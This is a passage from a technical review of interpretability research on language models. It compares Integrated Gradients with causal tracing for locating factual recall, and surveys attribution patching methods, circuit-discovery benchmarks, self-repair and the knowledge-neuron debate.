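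| Value per site | Norm | Not stated | Not stated, possibly a rescaled norm | Absolute value of the signed sum |
| Layers per score | One | One | One | Ten |
| Sample | 5 prompts, shown singly | Average over 500 | Average over 1,000 | Average over the correctly answered facts among 1,209 |
| Comparison | By eye | Best layer, then editing | By eye | Rank correlation |
| Result | Scattered maps | Layer 1 against layer 17 | "Closely match" | 0.90 and 0.98 |

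No two of these studies differ in only one setting, so none of the explanations below has been tested directly. But the evidence makes some of them unlikely.

The choice of model cannot fully explain the different results, because three of the studies used GPT-2 XL and still reached different conclusions. Ten-layer windows cannot fully explain them either. Meng and colleagues' 2022 paper used no windows for hidden states in either method, yet found a clear pattern with only one of them. The code that Sarti and colleagues published has no windows either. In Chun and Hur's case, a ten-layer window can shift an isolated peak by at most five layers, so it could move the peak from layer 1 to layer 17 only if the IG scores also had a broad, lower hump in the middle layers.

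Averaging over many prompts would smooth a noisy map, which may explain part of the contrast between five separate maps and an average of 1,000. But causal tracing showed its pattern on the same five prompts without averaging. Inseq also presents maps for individual prompts and describes them as showing the role of intermediate layers at the last subject token. Because these are selected examples, they show that a single gradient can reveal the pattern in one prompt, but not how often it does.

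The contrast between a right and a wrong answer looks like a promising explanation. A state that merely signals "the answer is a city" should raise both Madrid and Paris, and subtracting one from the other ought to remove that shared part. With probabilities, though, the subtraction usually does very little. If $z_a$ is the model's logit for token $a$, then

$$\frac{\partial P[a]}{\partial m} = P[a]\left(\frac{\partial z_a}{\partial m} - \sum_j P[j]\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial m}\right)$$

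The gradient of each answer's probability is proportional to that probability. If Madrid has a probability of 0.27 and Paris 0.01, Paris has one twenty-seventh of Madrid's weight in the contrast, and the map is close to the one for Madrid alone. The contrast would matter more for a difference of logits, or for prompts on which the model gives the wrong answer a substantial probability. The log-probability that Park and Jo used is an even less likely cause. Its gradient is the probability's gradient divided by $P[o]$, so it rescales the whole map for a fact without changing the order of its sites. An average over facts then gives more weight to those with a lower $P[o]$.

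The norm is the most obvious possible cause of the 2022 result, since it discards the signs that connect IG to the indirect effect. But if Sarti and colleagues also plotted norms, then taking a norm is not enough by itself to scatter a map. The two norms may still differ, because the scores in *Inseq* include the activation as a factor, while the 2022 norms may have left out the distance. Captum has an option that leaves out the distance, so either version would have been easy to produce. How Meng and colleagues computed their norms is still the largest gap in the record.

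### Rescaling, early layers and the path from zero

The rescaling in *Inseq* suggests an explanation for the gap between Chun and Hur on one side and Sarti and colleagues on the other. If each layer's scores add up to 1 across the tokens of a prompt, the map shows how a layer divides its credit among tokens and hides how much credit the layer has. Suppose the raw scores were these:

| Layer | Last subject token, raw | All other tokens, raw | Last subject token after rescaling |
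|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 0.25 |
| 17 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |

The same gradients would point to layer 1 with raw scores and to layer 17 with rescaled ones. The two studies would then not contradict each other, provided Sarti and colleagues used the rescaling that appears in the later code, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

Scoring neurons instead of module outputs makes almost no difference when the scores are summed with their signs. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' activations plus a constant vector, so multiplying each neuron's activation by its gradient and adding up the results gives the same total as doing so for the module's output, apart from the term for the constant. The difference between Chun and Hur's neuron scores and the module scores in the other studies must therefore come from the integration path, the unstated way of combining neurons, or both.

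There is also good reason to expect a high IG score in layer 1, because with a zero baseline IG credits neurons, like hidden states, for processing that the model needs for any sentence, such as identifying ordinary words. Causal tracing does not credit processing that the corrupted run still performs. *Darkness Visible* found that largely the same neurons scored highest for "Paris" and "Jupiter", which fits this account, although that replication covered a single layer.

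Park and Jo's scores also imply a zero baseline, and they matched causal tracing. But tracing in LLaDA and Dream peaks in the early to middle layers and then declines, so a bias towards early layers would be hard to notice there, as the calculation with 28 layers shows. The same bias would be obvious in GPT-2 XL, where tracing peaks about a third of the way up. Computing a gradient score on GPT-2 XL with Park and Jo's signed sums and no rescaling would help settle this, but none of the four studies did so.

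This leaves the path itself. A single gradient in the clean run describes the model in a state it really reaches. IG from a zero baseline also averages in gradients at states that the model never produces, and for hidden states the shape of the network gives some of these a great deal of influence. GPT-2 normalises a hidden state, which brings it to a standard size, before any module reads it. Take the final hidden state $h$ at the last token, and let $F(h)$ be the probability of "Seattle" computed from it. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, shrinking the state changes nothing:

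$$F(\alpha h) = F(h) \quad\text{for } \alpha > 0, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \nabla F(\alpha h) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\nabla F(h)$$

When the state is scaled to a hundredth of its normal size, the gradient becomes a hundred times as large. The average over a path from zero therefore depends heavily on states near zero. Differentiating the first equation with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha = 1$ also gives $h \cdot \nabla F(h) = 0$, so the signed product of gradient and activation is zero at the one site where restoring the state must recover the whole answer.

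The equations hold only roughly for hidden states in earlier layers, because later modules add vectors that do not shrink with the state. The pull towards the start of the path should remain, but it should be weaker for MLP outputs, since each is only one term in the sum that the model normalises. This fits the results, because the two studies that found agreement scored MLP outputs and used only the clean end of the path. It also suggests that replacing the norms in the 2022 maps with signed sums would not have been enough if their baseline was a zero state. This argument is inferred from the architecture, and it does not apply to those maps if they used another baseline, such as the states from a run on exclamation marks.

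The scattered maps seem more likely to come from the baseline and the path than from the norm alone, though I hold this view loosely because little is known about the 2022 calculation. Chun and Hur's layer 1 result seems to measure something different from what causal tracing measures.

### An experiment that would decide it

The natural starting point is single-site IG in the corrupted run, with the corrupted state as its baseline, because its signed sums must reproduce the causal tracing map apart from numerical error. A researcher could begin there, with GPT-2 XL and the noise from 2022, and change one setting at a time:

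- the value per site, from the signed sum to the norm of the scores and then to the norm of the average gradient;
- the baseline, from the corrupted state to zero and to the state from a run on exclamation marks;
- the surrounding run, from corrupted to clean;
- the moving sites, from one hidden state to the whole layer;
- the number of points on the path, from 50 to the clean end alone;
- the output measure, from probability to log-probability and to a difference of logits;
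- the scale, from raw scores to scores that add up to 1 in each layer.

A second series would do the same for MLP outputs. Its starting version moves ten neighbouring outputs together, so its total equals the effect of restoring that window of ten.

The comparison should use prompts on which the model plausibly recalls the fact, since Saynova and colleagues found that guesses and shortcuts give different traces. It should measure agreement over all tokens and layers, both prompt by prompt and on the average map, and report the location of the peak beside the correlation. Comparing two tracing maps made from separate noise draws would show how much agreement is possible. For a seven-token prompt, moving each of 336 hidden states through 50 points takes 16,800 forward and backward passes for every draw of noise, so a hundred prompts would be more realistic than a thousand.

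The researcher should also work backwards from the settings that produced the scattered maps. Several of the changes may each be enough to destroy the pattern, in which case reversing only one would leave the map just as scattered. Since the original baseline is unknown, the researcher would have to try several baselines for this part until one reproduced the published figures.

If replacing the signed sum with a norm removes the pattern while the corrupted baseline stays in place, the 2022 result came from how the IG scores were plotted. If the pattern survives the norm but disappears when the baseline changes, the two methods were comparing the clean run with different alternatives. The strongest evidence against IG would be if a single gradient identified the early site but IG with 50 points along the path did not, using the same zero baseline and MLP outputs.

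## How well gradients predict interventions

Outside the literature on factual recall, researchers often use gradients to predict what an intervention would do, because this takes less compute than running it. Such a prediction is easier to test than a map of importance, because a researcher can run the intervention and compare the result with the prediction. Most of the tests so far involve grammar, names and arithmetic, and only a few involve facts. In many of these tests, a single gradient badly misestimates the size of an effect, and several methods now correct for this. A harder problem is that interventions that change one component at a time can miss components that matter together.

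### Attribution patching

Let $z$ be a component's activation in the clean run, $z^*$ its activation in the corrupted run, and $L$ the output measure, such as a logit difference. Noising replaces $z$ with $z^*$ and changes the output by $L(z^*) - L(z)$. Attribution patching estimates this change from the slope in the clean run:

$$L(z^*) - L(z) \approx (z^* - z)\cdot \nabla L(z)$$

This first-order estimate follows the tangent to the curve at $z$ instead of the curve itself. Apart from its sign, it equals an IG score that uses the corrupted value as the baseline and evaluates the gradient at a single point, the clean end of the path.

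One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives $z$ and $z^*$ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient, so the gradient method takes three passes in total. Activation patching needs a separate run for each component. GPT-2 XL has 7 × 48 × 6,400 = 2,150,400 neuron activations on the seven tokens of "The Space Needle is in downtown", so patching each one takes about two million runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, put the number of neuron activations at 2.7 billion for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights.

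The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly between the two values. Otherwise the error grows quickly with distance. For example, suppose $L(z) = z^2$ and the clean value is 3. Moving to 2 changes $L$ by −5, but the tangent predicts −6. Moving to 1 changes it by −8, but the tangent predicts −12. Doubling the distance quadruples the error, from 1 to 4.

Nearly all the tests below estimate the effects of noising, whereas causal tracing is a denoising method. To predict the results of causal tracing, one would multiply the gradient from the corrupted run by $z - z^*$. Kramár and colleagues examined denoising only briefly, so good results for noising may not carry over to Meng and colleagues' causal tracing maps.

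### Poor estimates, good circuits

Much of this work aims to find circuits, which are small parts of a network that can produce a given behaviour without the rest. Researchers usually describe a circuit as a set of components, such as attention heads and MLP modules, and the edges between them. An edge is the contribution one component's output makes to a later component's input. GPT-2 small, with 144 attention heads and 12 MLP modules, has 32,491 edges.

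Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of corrupting each edge and keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. They compared the results with circuits that earlier researchers had worked out largely by hand for three tasks. These were the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, giving an end year later than a start year, and completing the documentation of a Python function in a smaller model. On two of the three tasks, EAP separated the edges of the known circuit from the others better than ACDC, an automated search that patches edges one at a time.

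The gradient estimates were poor on the Python task, where Syed and colleagues also measured each edge's true effect by patching it. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, so the estimates were typically about twice the true effects. For the edge with the largest estimate, they moved the activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The output rose and then flattened, so extrapolating from the gradient at the clean value overestimated the effect.

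Both results can hold because recovering a circuit only requires its edges to score higher than the rest. Suppose that 96 of a network's 100 edges have no effect and score zero, while the other four have true effects of 1, 2, 3 and 4 but estimated effects of 10, 1, 1 and 1. $R^2$ is only 0.11, yet any threshold between 0 and 1 selects the right four edges. The real scores for the John and Mary task followed a similar pattern, with only six edges outside the known circuit scoring beyond ±0.25.

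Agreement with a known circuit is also a weaker result than it seems. Syed and colleagues point out that circuits found by people are imperfect, and a circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still not work. Researchers usually test whether a circuit works by corrupting every edge outside it and measuring its faithfulness, the fraction of the difference between the clean and corrupted outputs that remains. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* reports that the smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the known components had a faithfulness of zero for the John and Mary task and 51% for the task with years. In a test of grammatical agreement, EAP failed largely because it missed one crucial edge, from the token vectors to the first MLP module.

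### Averaging over blended prompts

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* proposes to replace EAP's single gradient with an average, as IG does. The method, EAP-IG, runs the model on $m$ blends of the two prompts. Let $x$ and $x^*$ be the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts. The score of an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

$$(z_u^* - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\!\left(x^* + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x^*)\right)$$

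where $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. With $m = 1$ the formula reduces to EAP. The path runs through the token vectors, and the activations inside the network follow it, so this is the shortcut that resembles conductance without being equal to it.

The paper tests EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small, with $m = 5$. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six. In the task closest to factual recall, the model sees a prompt such as "Tirana, the capital of", and the expected answer is "Albania". EAP-IG's circuits scored at least 0.2 higher in faithfulness on this task at every circuit size. On the agreement task, EAP's circuits were useless until they had 1,000 edges. On the John and Mary task, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits chosen by real patching quickly passed 0.8.

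There is mixed evidence that EAP-IG works because it predicts the effects of patching better than EAP does. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the true effects on every task, always higher than EAP's. However, its average error was not consistently smaller, and EAP ranked the full set of edges more accurately. Most of those edges hardly matter, so we learn little about a circuit from their order. EAP-IG generally ranked edges better only among the top 50 or so, which determine whether a small circuit works.

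The number of blends matters little. Three were enough, although Sundararajan and colleagues recommended 20 to 300 points for ordinary IG. Even averaging two gradients, one from the clean run and one from the corrupted run, matched or beat EAP-IG on every task except agreement. The $z^2$ example suggests why. As $z$ goes from 3 to 1, the slopes at the two ends are 6 and 2, their average is 4, and −2 × 4 gives the true change of −8. Averaging the two end slopes gives the exact change for any quadratic. Inside a network, this average also combines a first-order estimate of noising with one of denoising, so it can detect components that one of the two estimates would miss.

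Marks and colleagues' version moves the activations themselves, one set of parallel components at a time. This stays closer to the patch it estimates, but the computation required grows with the number of layers, and in GPT-2 small it found circuits of about the same faithfulness. The AutoCircuit software package moves the activations of all components at once, so its estimate no longer corresponds to any single patch. This method did worse than EAP-IG on five of the six tasks.

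### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues focused on components that have a large effect but a small estimated effect. These misses are worse than false alarms because a researcher can catch a false alarm by patching the highest-scoring components and discarding those that have no effect, but will never test a component near the bottom of the list. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons for such misses and built a corrected method, AtP*.

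Attention is one reason that gradients can mispredict the effect of an intervention. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can read, and converts the resulting scores into weights between 0 and 1. When a single key changes, its weight follows the S-shaped logistic curve. Suppose that its score relative to the other positions is 6 in the clean run and −6 in the corrupted run. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, but the curve is nearly flat at 6, so extrapolating from its slope there gives a fall of only 0.03. AtP* instead recomputes the attention weights with the corrupted query or key, then multiplies the actual change in the weights by the gradient of the output with respect to them. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two forward passes.

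The other reason is cancellation, which happens when a component pushes the output one way directly and the opposite way through later layers. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. A gradient that overestimates the indirect effect by 10% gives 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true total. AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the signal flowing back through that layer's modules, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When it blocks the layer responsible for the indirect effect, the direct effect is no longer cancelled.

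One test used a factual prompt. The clean version named the city as Barcelona and left Pythia-12B to supply "Spain", while the corrupted version was about Beijing and China. Blocking layers one at a time sharply improved the estimates for the three neurons whose effects the plain method had most underestimated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as the cancellation explanation predicts. The third had no direct effect, so the effects that cancelled must all have run through later layers.

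Cancellation depends heavily on the prompt, so this correction is less useful when results are averaged over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching for studying neurons across many prompts. They are less confident about using it for whole layers and windows of layers, where a patch makes a larger and less linear change, and suggest that ordinary patching may be better there. Causal tracing works with components of this size, namely hidden states and windows of ten module outputs. A short prompt has only a few hundred of them, so running the real intervention on each one is practical anyway.

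They also describe a check for large effects that the estimates might have missed. They patch random subsets of the components outside the top group and use the results to put a statistical upper limit on the largest effect that could remain among them. This is more useful than a good average correlation because it addresses the error that matters, overlooking a large effect, for the specific model and prompt being studied.

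### Changing the backward pass

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, kept the three passes of attribution patching but changed how the backward pass carries a signal through the network. Their rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that hands the output score back from layer to layer while trying to keep its total constant. The model computes its output as usual, and the changes affect only the backward pass:

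- Normalisation divides a hidden state by a measure of its size. The backward pass treats this divisor as a constant.
- A neuron's activation function amounts to multiplying the neuron's input by a factor that depends on that input. The backward pass treats the factor as a constant.
- Many newer models have MLP modules that multiply two signals together. The backward pass halves the gradient at this multiplication.

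The first rule addresses a problem from the comparison of factual-recall studies, where normalisation made the final hidden state times its gradient equal zero. If the divisor is treated as a constant, the logit is a linear function of the state, and the product equals the logit apart from constant terms. The halving rule prevents double counting. If two signals are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but multiplying each by its gradient and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24.

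Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patching on 100 John and Mary prompts in eight models. These are some of the correlations with the true effects:

| Model | MLP outputs: attribution patching | MLP outputs: RelP | Attention outputs: attribution patching | Attention outputs: RelP | Hidden states: attribution patching | Hidden states: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
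| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |

The improvement is largest for MLP outputs, which matter most in the debate about where models store facts. Attribution patching has a correlation of only 0.006 for these modules in GPT-2 large, but one badly misjudged module can bring a correlation close to zero. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP module behaves like an extension of the token vectors, and attribution patching is especially unreliable there. If most of the error comes from such a module, the other estimates could still be reasonable, which would help explain how two studies of factual recall obtained a map much like causal tracing's from a single gradient on MLP outputs.

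RelP's scores are not gradients of the real network, because RelP ignores how the normalisation and activation functions respond when their inputs change. No theorem guarantees that ignoring these responses brings the scores closer to the effects of patching. The evidence that it does is empirical and comes mostly from one task. In Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models, the scores correlate with patching effects at 0.55 to 0.62, which leaves most of the variance unexplained.

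The methods differ in cost as well as in what they change:

| Method | Change from a single clean gradient | Cost for each pair of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, EAP | None | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
| EAP-IG over inputs | Averages gradients over blended prompts | Typically five backward passes |
| EAP-IG over activations | Averages gradients while one layer's activations move | Typically five backward passes for each layer |
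| AtP* | Recomputes attention weights and blocks each layer in turn | About one backward pass for each layer |
| RelP | Freezes or halves parts of the backward pass | Two forward passes and one backward pass |

### Results on a common benchmark

Each of these papers uses its own tasks and measures. *MIB* provides a shared test with four models and four kinds of task: the John and Mary sentences, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. For each method, it builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plots faithfulness against size. One of its two scores is the area between this curve and perfect faithfulness, so 0 is best. The table gives some of these scores. The averages for Llama 3.1 cover five sets of questions.

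| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Average, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | Not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| RelP | Not run | Not run | Not run | 0.08 |

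*MIB* ranks EAP-IG over inputs first on average across both its scores, but the lead is small, and EAP, which uses a single gradient, did slightly better on Llama 3.1 by this measure. Averaging over a path clearly helped on the John and Mary task in Qwen, but in one version it made science questions harder to localise. IG therefore may not improve on a single gradient for a new model and task.

The RelP figure comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes RelP as the best method on this benchmark. RelP was best or tied for best on three of the five sets, but its average only equals EAP's. The paper has a stronger result for smaller components. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of about 200 MLP neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly. Circuits made from individual numbers in the MLP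 modules' outputs had to be about 100 times as large. RelP found better neuron circuits with one backward pass than IG did with ten.

Arora and colleagues also applied RelP to a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires two facts to answer. With a baseline of zero, RelP selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these with meaningful automatic descriptions, sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for naming a capital, and multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Of the six interventions, only changing the group for the general idea of a state left the top answer unchanged. Across 50 such questions, rescaling a single neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

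These interventions are good evidence that gradients can find neurons with a specific role in recalling a fact. They are less informative about the full list, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and did not test the other 234 in the same way.

The method that topped the benchmark's public leaderboard in 2026 learns its scores by training. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Matryoshka Attribution*. All components start with equal scores. Each training step picks a circuit size at random and turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to that size. Each component then receives a blend of its clean and corrupted activations according to its weight, and training adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its clean answer. The paper proves that after one step of simple gradient descent, the expected scores match those of a form of IG that weights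 some parts of the path more than others. In later steps, each component's score also depends on which others are likely to be in the circuit with it.

Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 on the leaderboard for the benchmark's other measure, the area under the faithfulness curve, while the runner-up scored 1.95. Circuits that exactly matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 therefore means that the circuits favoured the right answer several times more strongly than the full model does, because they leave out components that push against it. The paper itself criticises this measure for having no upper limit and for giving most of its weight to large circuits. The result is impressive if the aim is to find the components that support an answer, but it is weaker evidence that the circuits describe how the full model arrives at that answer.

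### Circuits that survive rewording

Every score so far depends on the corrupted prompt. Changing the corruption, or even just the sentence template, can produce a different circuit for the same task. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by using no corrupted prompts. Its method computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to its weights and averages it over several paraphrases of each task example. The averaging is meant to cancel the effects of wording and keep those of the task.

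They then apply singular value decomposition to the averaged gradients from all examples, for the attention weights and MLP weights of each layer, to find a few directions that account for 95% of the gradients' total squared size. A head or MLP weight matrix scores highly if it makes up a large share of those directions and if its layer's gradients point the same way from one example to the next.

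On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, Zhang and colleagues report results comparable to or better than those of EAP and its variants. For the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, every head in their top ten belonged to the known circuit. Their method doesn't predict the effect of any particular patch, since it has no second activation to patch in, and it ranks parts of the weights instead of states in a run. Patching still confirms many of the parts it ranks highly, which suggests that some of the structure it finds does not depend on how the experimenter corrupted the prompt. But both models are small, and attention heads in the John and Mary task are among the easiest targets.

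### Redundancy and self-repair

In the table of benchmark scores, real patching produced much worse circuits for Qwen than EAP did, even though it measures the exact effect that EAP only estimates. On a small network that *MIB*'s team trained to contain a known circuit, real patching separated the true edges from the others with a score of 0.28, where 1 is perfect. A random order scored 0.44 and EAP-IG over activations scored 0.81. Real patching is slow, so the team ran it on fewer examples, which may account for part of the difference. They also point to a deeper limitation, that the effect of corrupting one edge may be a poor predictor of the effect of corrupting many together.

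In the toy networks with two mediators, noising one mediator has no effect if either alone can produce the answer. In real models, later components can also change what they do when an earlier one fails, which McGrath and colleagues (2023) called self-repair in *The Hydra Effect*. As Kramár and colleagues describe the finding, patching often assigns a component much less importance than its direct contribution to the output would suggest, because later components compensate.

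A small example separates the gradient's mistake from the patch's. Let a component's activation $a$ be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and let a backup become active once $a$ falls below one half:

$$y = a + \max(0, \tfrac{1}{2} - a)$$

In the clean run $y$ is 1, all of it from $a$. Corrupting $a$ lowers $y$ only to ½, because the backup supplies the rest. The gradient in the clean run is 1, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 1 and overestimates the effect of the patch. The gradient is 1 on half of the IG path and 0 on the other half, so IG gives ½, which matches the patch's effect exactly. But the single gradient is a better measure of how much $a$ contributed when the model was working normally.

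The backup is even harder to detect because it contributes nothing in the clean run, so disabling it alone has no effect. Disabling both components lowers $y$ from 1 to 0, which is twice the sum of their separate effects. Kramár and colleagues suggest that AtP* may help with some cases of self-repair, because blocking a later layer in the backward pass also blocks that layer's compensation, but they do not test this directly.

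One could instead measure direct effects, which ignore how later modules respond. These are easy to compute exactly for every component, without a gradient approximation. But they can't replace patching, because the model computes its prediction from the last position only, so components at earlier token positions have no direct effect on the next word. A map of direct effects would show no effect at the last subject token of "The Space Needle" at any layer.

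A 2026 study of reward models, which score the answers of other models, found a mean rank correlation of −0.256 between attribution and intervention. The study measured attribution as each component's direct linear contribution to the score, whereas IG averages gradients along a path. The negative correlation is a reason not to treat direct contributions as causal importance, but it doesn't show how well IG would have predicted the interventions.

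Ye (2026) provides a clearer case of redundancy, in four-layer models that reverse or sort sequences. The rank correlation between gradient scores and intervention effects was 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting. Some attention heads had high gradient scores but seemed to do little when Ye removed them. Removing these heads one at a time reduced accuracy by 3.1%, while removing them together reduced it by 43.8%.

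The joint removal showed that these heads mattered a great deal as a group. Single removals had understated this because the rest of the group could cover for each one, so the low correlation does not necessarily mean that the gradients exaggerated the heads' importance. Ye's scores were also norms of the gradients with respect to the weights. They involve no baseline, path or distance travelled, so the correlation of 0.27 does not estimate how well IG predicts patching.

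Causal tracing restores sites instead of removing them, but it has a similar weakness to single removals. It restores one site at a time, so it misses sites that recover the answer only in combination. Multi-component causal tracing, presented in 2026 at the conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, addresses this by tracing several components together. The windows of ten layers in the 2022 maps were already a limited version of this idea, but each window was fixed in advance as a group of neighbouring layers at one token. Hochman and colleagues found gaps between the layers that a fact required, so components that work together need not be neighbours.

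Testing groups of hidden states freely is difficult because there are so many. The Space Needle prompt has 336 hidden states in GPT-2 XL, which form 56,280 pairs and more than six million triples. Gradients along a joint path are a reasonable way to choose which groups to try. In the toy network where either of two mediators is enough, joint IG picks out both, even though noising either one alone has no effect. Three patching runs, one for each mediator and one for both together, then show whether one is enough or both are needed.

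## From a located site to stored knowledge

Integrated Gradients and causal tracing both examine activations, but a model can store a fact between runs only in its weights. To connect the two, some researchers look for single neurons whose weights might hold a fact, while others rewrite the weights at a traced site and check whether the model's answer changes. Both approaches have produced interventions that work, but this is weaker evidence of where the model stored the fact than it first appears.

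### Knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* proposed that a few MLP neurons express each fact. Its experiments used BERT, which fills in masked words, and 27,738 facts whose relations had about nine wordings each. For prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a mask, Dai and colleagues scored the MLP neurons at the masked position with single-unit IG, using a baseline of zero and 20 steps. They kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score, then narrowed these to the ones that recurred in most wordings of the fact. This second step should remove neurons that respond to grammar or to a particular word.

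This procedure left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the topmost layers. Dai and colleagues had adjusted the recurrence threshold for each relation until the average fell between two and five, so the overlap between facts is more informative than the count. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. When they chose neurons by activation instead of IG, the figures were 2.85 and 1.92. IG therefore found much more specific neurons, although a neuron that is shared by the facts about Dublin and Paris cannot by itself specify either city.

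The layers in which these neurons are found also depend on the token position examined. BERT makes its prediction at the masked position, so the neurons correspond to the late site in causal tracing, not to the last subject token. Finding them in the top layers does not contradict the middle-layer MLP effect that Meng and colleagues found at the subject.

Dai and colleagues then intervened on the neurons found by the gradient search. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29.03% of its original value, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. When neurons were chosen by activation instead, zeroing them lowered the probability by 1.47%, and doubling their activations also lowered it, by 1.27%.

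The suppression test is not fully independent of the Integrated Gradients (IG) scores. Each score already equals the fall in probability from setting that neuron alone to zero, so suppressing high-scoring neurons had to lower the probability unless the neurons interacted strongly. Doubling the activations is a better test because it takes them beyond the range that IG covered.

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* also reports an edit to the weights that was meant to replace one answer with another. The edit subtracts the old answer's word vector from the vector that each located neuron adds to the hidden state, then adds eight times the new answer's word vector. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when random neurons were edited. This shows that the located neurons influence the answer, but the edit failed about two times in three.

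### Grammar and rewording

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. They used sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and looked for the neurons behind the choice between "this", "that", "these" and "those". In BERT they found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. The plural neuron turned up for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun. Setting it to zero also made other plural words less likely, including "several" and "both", which were not used in the search. But it also made "scattered" less likely, which is not grammatically plural but tends to come before plural nouns.

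Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP modules hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. The grammar result doesn't establish this, since a model must store grammar somewhere too, and the same kind of neuron could store both grammar and facts. It does show that the search can succeed without finding anything factual. A stronger objection is that changing the neurons has small effects. Suppressing the number neurons reversed the model's choice of word in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which editing through knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

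Dai and colleagues' filter assumes that different wordings of a fact use the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Knowledge Localization*. For each fact, they divided the number of neurons that the search found for more than one wording by the number it found for at least one. If one wording gives neurons 1, 2 and 3 and another gives 3, 4 and 5, the score is 1/5. They called a fact inconsistent if its score was below a chosen threshold. In LLaMA3-8B, three localisation methods all classified the same 77% of facts as inconsistent, and in GPT-2 the figure was 42%. These percentages depend on the threshold, but the scores themselves were low. With Dai and colleagues' method, even the consistent facts in LLaMA3-8B averaged 0.16.

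Erasing the neurons found for one wording gave a similar result. In LLaMA3-8B, the erasure's effect on other wordings scored 0.30 for consistent facts and 0.04 for inconsistent ones. Erasing the neurons for all wordings of an inconsistent fact raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40 but more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Chen and colleagues propose that knowledge neurons are tied to queries and that attention selects which of them to use. The attribution methods could instead cause some of the inconsistency, but they don't fully explain it, because the erasures for inconsistent facts also failed to carry over.

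Yona and colleagues (2026), who did not use IG, found neurons for individual entities that are much less sensitive to wording. They standardised each neuron's activation at the last token of the entity's name, then divided the square of the mean activation by the standard deviation across prompts about that entity, so that the score reflected both strength and consistency. In Qwen2.5-7B, most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, and they found similar stability for acronyms and for names in other languages. These results needn't conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, because a model could identify Obama through the same neuron every time and then retrieve his birthplace by different routes, depending on the question.

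*Darkness Visible* replies differently to Dai and colleagues, arguing that the last MLP module of GPT-2 small mainly adjusts predictions that other modules have already formed. On 160 factual prompts, the summed contributions of most of that module's neurons put the correct word in the top ten only 18 times. This sum did well on "300,000 km per", where few continuations make sense, but ranked "Paris" 6,092nd for a prompt about France. This is good evidence against facts being stored in that one module. The paper leaves open whether the neurons Dai and colleagues identified in BERT also only route information, and allows that MLP modules in middle layers may do more to promote the right answer.

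### Neurons that back each other up

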